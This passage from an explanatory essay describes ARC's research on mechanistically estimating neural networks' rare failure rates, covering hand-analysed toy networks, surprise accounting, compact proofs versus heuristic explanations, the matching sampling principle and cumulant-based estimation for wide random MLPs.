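where A and B are positive numbers that come from W_out. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₁ is smaller and negative when x₀ is smaller.

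If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, the network would never make a mistake. ARC built such a network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, and its Δ is 2(x₀ − x₁). The trained network has different weights and occasionally makes mistakes.

To find the trained network's mistakes, we can divide the possible inputs into six regions, three for positive x₀ and three for negative x₀. In two of the six, only a is active. Δ is then negative, and the limits on p, q, r and s guarantee that x₀ is the smaller number, so the network is right. In another two, only b is active, and the network is right for the same reason. Both units are active only when x₀ and x₁ are fairly close together. For positive x₀, this gives

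Δ = (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁,

and the formula for negative x₀ is similar. The network would always be right here if Ap + Br were equal to A + B, but the two differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. As a result, the network changes its answer not where x₁ = x₀ but where x₁ is about 0.05% larger or smaller than x₀. If it changes at x₁ = 1.0005x₀, for example, it gets the pair 1 and 1.0003 wrong.

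We can now calculate the error rate. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the mistakes lie between the line x₁ = x₀ and a line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048. The angle between two such lines is about half the difference in slope, or 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one thin wedge for positive x₀ and another for negative x₀, so their angles add up to 1/2,048. Because every direction from the origin is equally likely, the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle:

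(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

ARC reports that the calculated rate is very close to the measured rate, which would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate by sampling. The calculation also identifies the inputs that cause the failures, which generalisation bounds and most forecasts cannot do. It applies to this particular network. If we retrained the network with another seed, the coefficients would probably differ a little, but we could use the same method to find the new error rate.

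### Counting the surprise

For a network this small, it is fairly clear that the explanation is complete. ARC wants a test of completeness that would also work for networks that are too complicated to judge by eye. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

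Both parts are measured in bits. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the network that we had to look up because we could not predict them. The surprise given the explanation is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation assigns to what the network does.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row. It is less surprising once we notice that the last gate is an OR, because the OR of two random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time. The surprise disappears when we notice that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, so one of the OR's inputs is always TRUE.

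| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation of the ten-weight network has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four accounts for 14 bits. ARC counts another 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the four regions where only one unit is active, though judging by the equations above, these comparisons seem to follow from the sizes already checked. The largest part, 22 bits, comes from the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, where each match to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation gives nearly the exact error rate.

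ARC says we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Training had to make the coefficients in those two regions nearly equal, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it would be much harder to make for a large model.

In surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has simply memorised its data, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This fits Feldman's theory, in which a learner sometimes has to memorise labels that follow no pattern.

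ARC also judges mechanistic estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computing, which is easier to apply. For rare behaviour, we have to measure the error in the estimated failure rate relative to the actual rate. Otherwise, an estimate of 100% accuracy would again look almost perfect.

### Where understanding stops

ARC also studied a network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to deal with several regions at once. Their estimates of the network's accuracy are about as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure than they were about the smaller network. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99%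 of the time.

The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 hidden units. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and nobody at ARC fully understands it. They did work out what some of its units do. For example, two units, u and v, change at each step approximately as follows:

new u = ReLU(u + v),

new v = ReLU(x − u − v),

where x is the latest number. The sum u + v is the largest number so far (or 0, if all have been negative). If x is larger than that, v becomes the difference, and the sum rises to x. Three other units build on these two. One calculates how far the latest number falls below the largest so far, and the other two do the same but each leave out one recent number. The researchers extended the idea of leaving out one number to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

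But this does not explain the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that don't fit the pattern, and the descriptions of the five are only approximate. ARC has not worked out how these small discrepancies add up, so it can't deduce the 95.3%. Similarly, a correct description of some parts of a larger model may be of little help in predicting how often the model fails.

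ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with as little error as sampling for the same amount of computing. It suggests testing any method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so that a method can't succeed by luck. Readers have made some progress. One found that the activity of four units closely fits a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reported that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by numbers that should not matter. These readers relied partly on observing the network as it ran, and none reported deducing its accuracy from the weights.

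The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the method that worked for ten weights cannot simply be extended. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model should be able to understand AlgZoo's networks first.

### Why proofs give loose guarantees

The unexplained parts of a network are an even greater problem for someone who wants a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy.

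One way to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long, since even a list of four whole numbers from 1 to 64 has almost 17 million possible values. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues found proofs between these extremes by using their knowledge of the network's mechanism to avoid checking every case. According to ARC, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better limits for their length, but the best limit still became looser as the proofs became shorter. This gives some support to the idea that understanding a network means being able to compress it.

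The limits become loose because a proof has to allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the task. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 small unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.01. If they all counted against the right answer, they would total 1 and change the answer, so a proof based only on their size cannot guarantee it. But if their directions are random and independent, the total will typically be about 0.1, and the chance that it outweighs the lead is less than one in a million. With 10,000 such effects, the worst case is 100, but the typical total is only about 1.

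ARC therefore prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason like this informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the natural estimate if we treat the digits as random. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the idea to the network that Gross and colleagues had studied. He estimated the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values, and ARC reports that his results were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven limits.

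That is an advantage for estimating average accuracy, but for rare behaviour the worst case also matters. Adversarial examples can work by making many small effects point in the same direction, as when 100 slight overlaps together imitated a cat in the earlier example. A proof covers such inputs, whereas an explanation that assumes random directions could badly underestimate how common they are or how easy they are to find. ARC proposes searching thoroughly for structure and revising the estimate whenever the search finds some. It still considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, and the results on small ones make that hard to dispute.

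### Can deduction always match sampling?

ARC believes that, with the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as good as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network design and θ its weights. The network's input consists of a context c and a random part x. We want to estimate μ(c), the average output over x for a given context. The estimator G is an algorithm that takes the weights, the context, an explanation π and a tolerance ε.

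The principle states that every network design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε above 0:

running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once,

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var(c),

and G is mechanistic. Var(c) is the variance of the output over x.

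The two formulas describe how well ordinary sampling performs. An average of N runs has an expected squared error of Var(c)/N. Here N is 1/ε², so with 10,000 runs ε is 0.01. The context is included because π could just contain the answer if there were only one average to estimate, but it is too short to list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

To support the principle, ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling could detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, some property of the circuit must be responsible, and π can describe that property.

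For example, the circuit might use the same input in several places. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for 1/8 of inputs, because all three bits have to be 1. A calculation that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. To correct this estimate, π only has to include the fact that both brackets contain x₂.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the 100 bits, and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but if π identifies the ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes much less computation than drawing 10,000 samples. If it has time for only half of them, it can assume that the rest are split evenly and still do slightly better than sampling.

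ARC generalises from such cases that if an estimator does worse than sampling, its explanation must have left something out. This is plausible but close to circular, because we could blame any failure on an incomplete explanation. The principle is substantive only because it limits the length of π. ARC defends the limit by arguing that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its size allows.

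The larger difficulty is that ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic". Sampling itself satisfies both formulas, so the principle is distinctive only because it requires a mechanistic method. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but it admits that this isn't entirely correct. The estimator in the last example runs the circuit on particular inputs, but it is mechanistic because it draws conclusions about other inputs only when there is a structural reason to. Until someone turns this criterion into a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, although researchers can test particular methods against sampling.

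Knowing that a good explanation exists is also of little use if nobody can find it. A stronger version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds π along the way, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. This version would suit idiosyncratic behaviour because the algorithm receives the same random seed as the training run and could record the chance events that made one network different from others.

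Both versions are conjectures. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use chess to illustrate how much the general idea implies. If it is true, we could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies.

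### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues at ARC showed that deduction can beat sampling for one kind of network. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to each result. The networks were untrained, with random weights. The task was to estimate each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

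The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate distribution of every unit's activity, without running the network. In a wide network, each unit adds up contributions from many others, so its total is close to a bell curve. If the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method corrects for departures from a bell curve by keeping track of cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first two orders are the means and the covariances. The higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness, and are all 0 for an exact bell curve.

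Let n be the network's width, the number of units in each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, their best algorithm achieves an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows with width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the algorithm was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in running time because nobody has optimised the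 code.

The method has a particular advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the last activation function to output 1 if a unit's total was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. At that probability, 5,695 samples have only a 1% chance of containing the event. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million, below which it was not much better than guessing zero.

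One alternative fitted a bell curve to samples of each unit's total, much like the simplest form of activation extrapolation on language models. It did worse because it left out lopsidedness, which has little effect near the middle of a distribution but a large effect in the tail. Estimating the lopsidedness from samples helped, but calculating it from the weights was more accurate.

These rare events are much simpler than the failures that worry developers. They are the far ends of smooth distributions in untrained networks, so no hidden phrase or unusual combination of features sets them off. For other rare events, a bell curve can greatly underestimate the probability. The toy network rejects one input in a million, but if we replaced the sum of its three features with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, we would estimate the chance of rejection at around 10⁻⁴⁰.

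ARC says that its method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would leave them out. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update an explanation after each step of training to include the cumulants that have become important. ARC has not yet found a way to do this and expects it to be much more difficult than the base case.

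Wu and colleagues came closest to testing mechanistic estimates on changing weights when they trained a small network to imitate a random one, estimating the loss mechanistically instead of by sampling. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random. If someone solved this problem, developers could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that had never occurred in any sample.

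The problem is not fully solved even for random networks. The method's error grows with the number of layers, while sampling's error does not. ARC has launched a contest, with a planned prize pool of at least $100,000, for better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, describes producing such methods for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

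### Explanations that nobody can read

Even if ARC succeeds, people may not be able to understand its explanations. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. It would be in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the rate of a given behaviour.

It is debatable whether this would count as a scientific explanation. Lillicrap and Kording would presumably say no, since they require an explanation that a person can understand. Thompson's aliens example supports the opposite view, that an explanation can be true even if nobody understands it. But a true explanation is of little use to science unless we have some reason to believe it.

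Predictions could provide that reason. If the algorithm estimated thousands of failure rates that were high enough to check by sampling, and nearly all were right, we would have good evidence that its explanation captured something real about the network. We could also change the input distribution or some of the weights, ask for a new estimate and check that too. An explanation that passed such tests would do much of what Woodward asks for, because it would show how the behaviour depends on the inputs and weights. It would also show how often similar outputs occur, which a single run of the network cannot.

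Those tests would be weakest for estimates of rare catastrophes, which matter most. If the algorithm put the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸, we could not confirm it by sampling, and the algorithm's success with common events might not extend to rare ones. We can check each step of a readable explanation, such as that of the ten-weight network, and see why the rare cases follow from it. If the explanation were unreadable, we could not tell whether the algorithm had wrongly treated two conditions as independent.

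An explanation can be too long for anyone to read and still be checkable. Mathematicians accept some proofs of this kind because a fairly simple program can check every step. ARC's explanations may not be checkable in this way, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify π. In ARC's example, the training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one that is unusual by chance. An algorithm that had access to the training process could report this, but the estimator could not check the report. ARC considers this acceptable if the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. Accuracy averaged over networks that could have been trained is much less reassuring to a developer who has only one network and is worried about a single rare failure.

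An unreadable explanation could therefore be scientific in the sense that it makes precise predictions that could be wrong. But it would give people less understanding than the account of the ten-weight network does, and less reason to trust it about events too rare to observe. It would be more useful if people could ask about parts of it, such as how much the estimate changes when one part of a prompt is removed. Such comparisons could make an odd output understandable, even if no one could understand the whole explanation.
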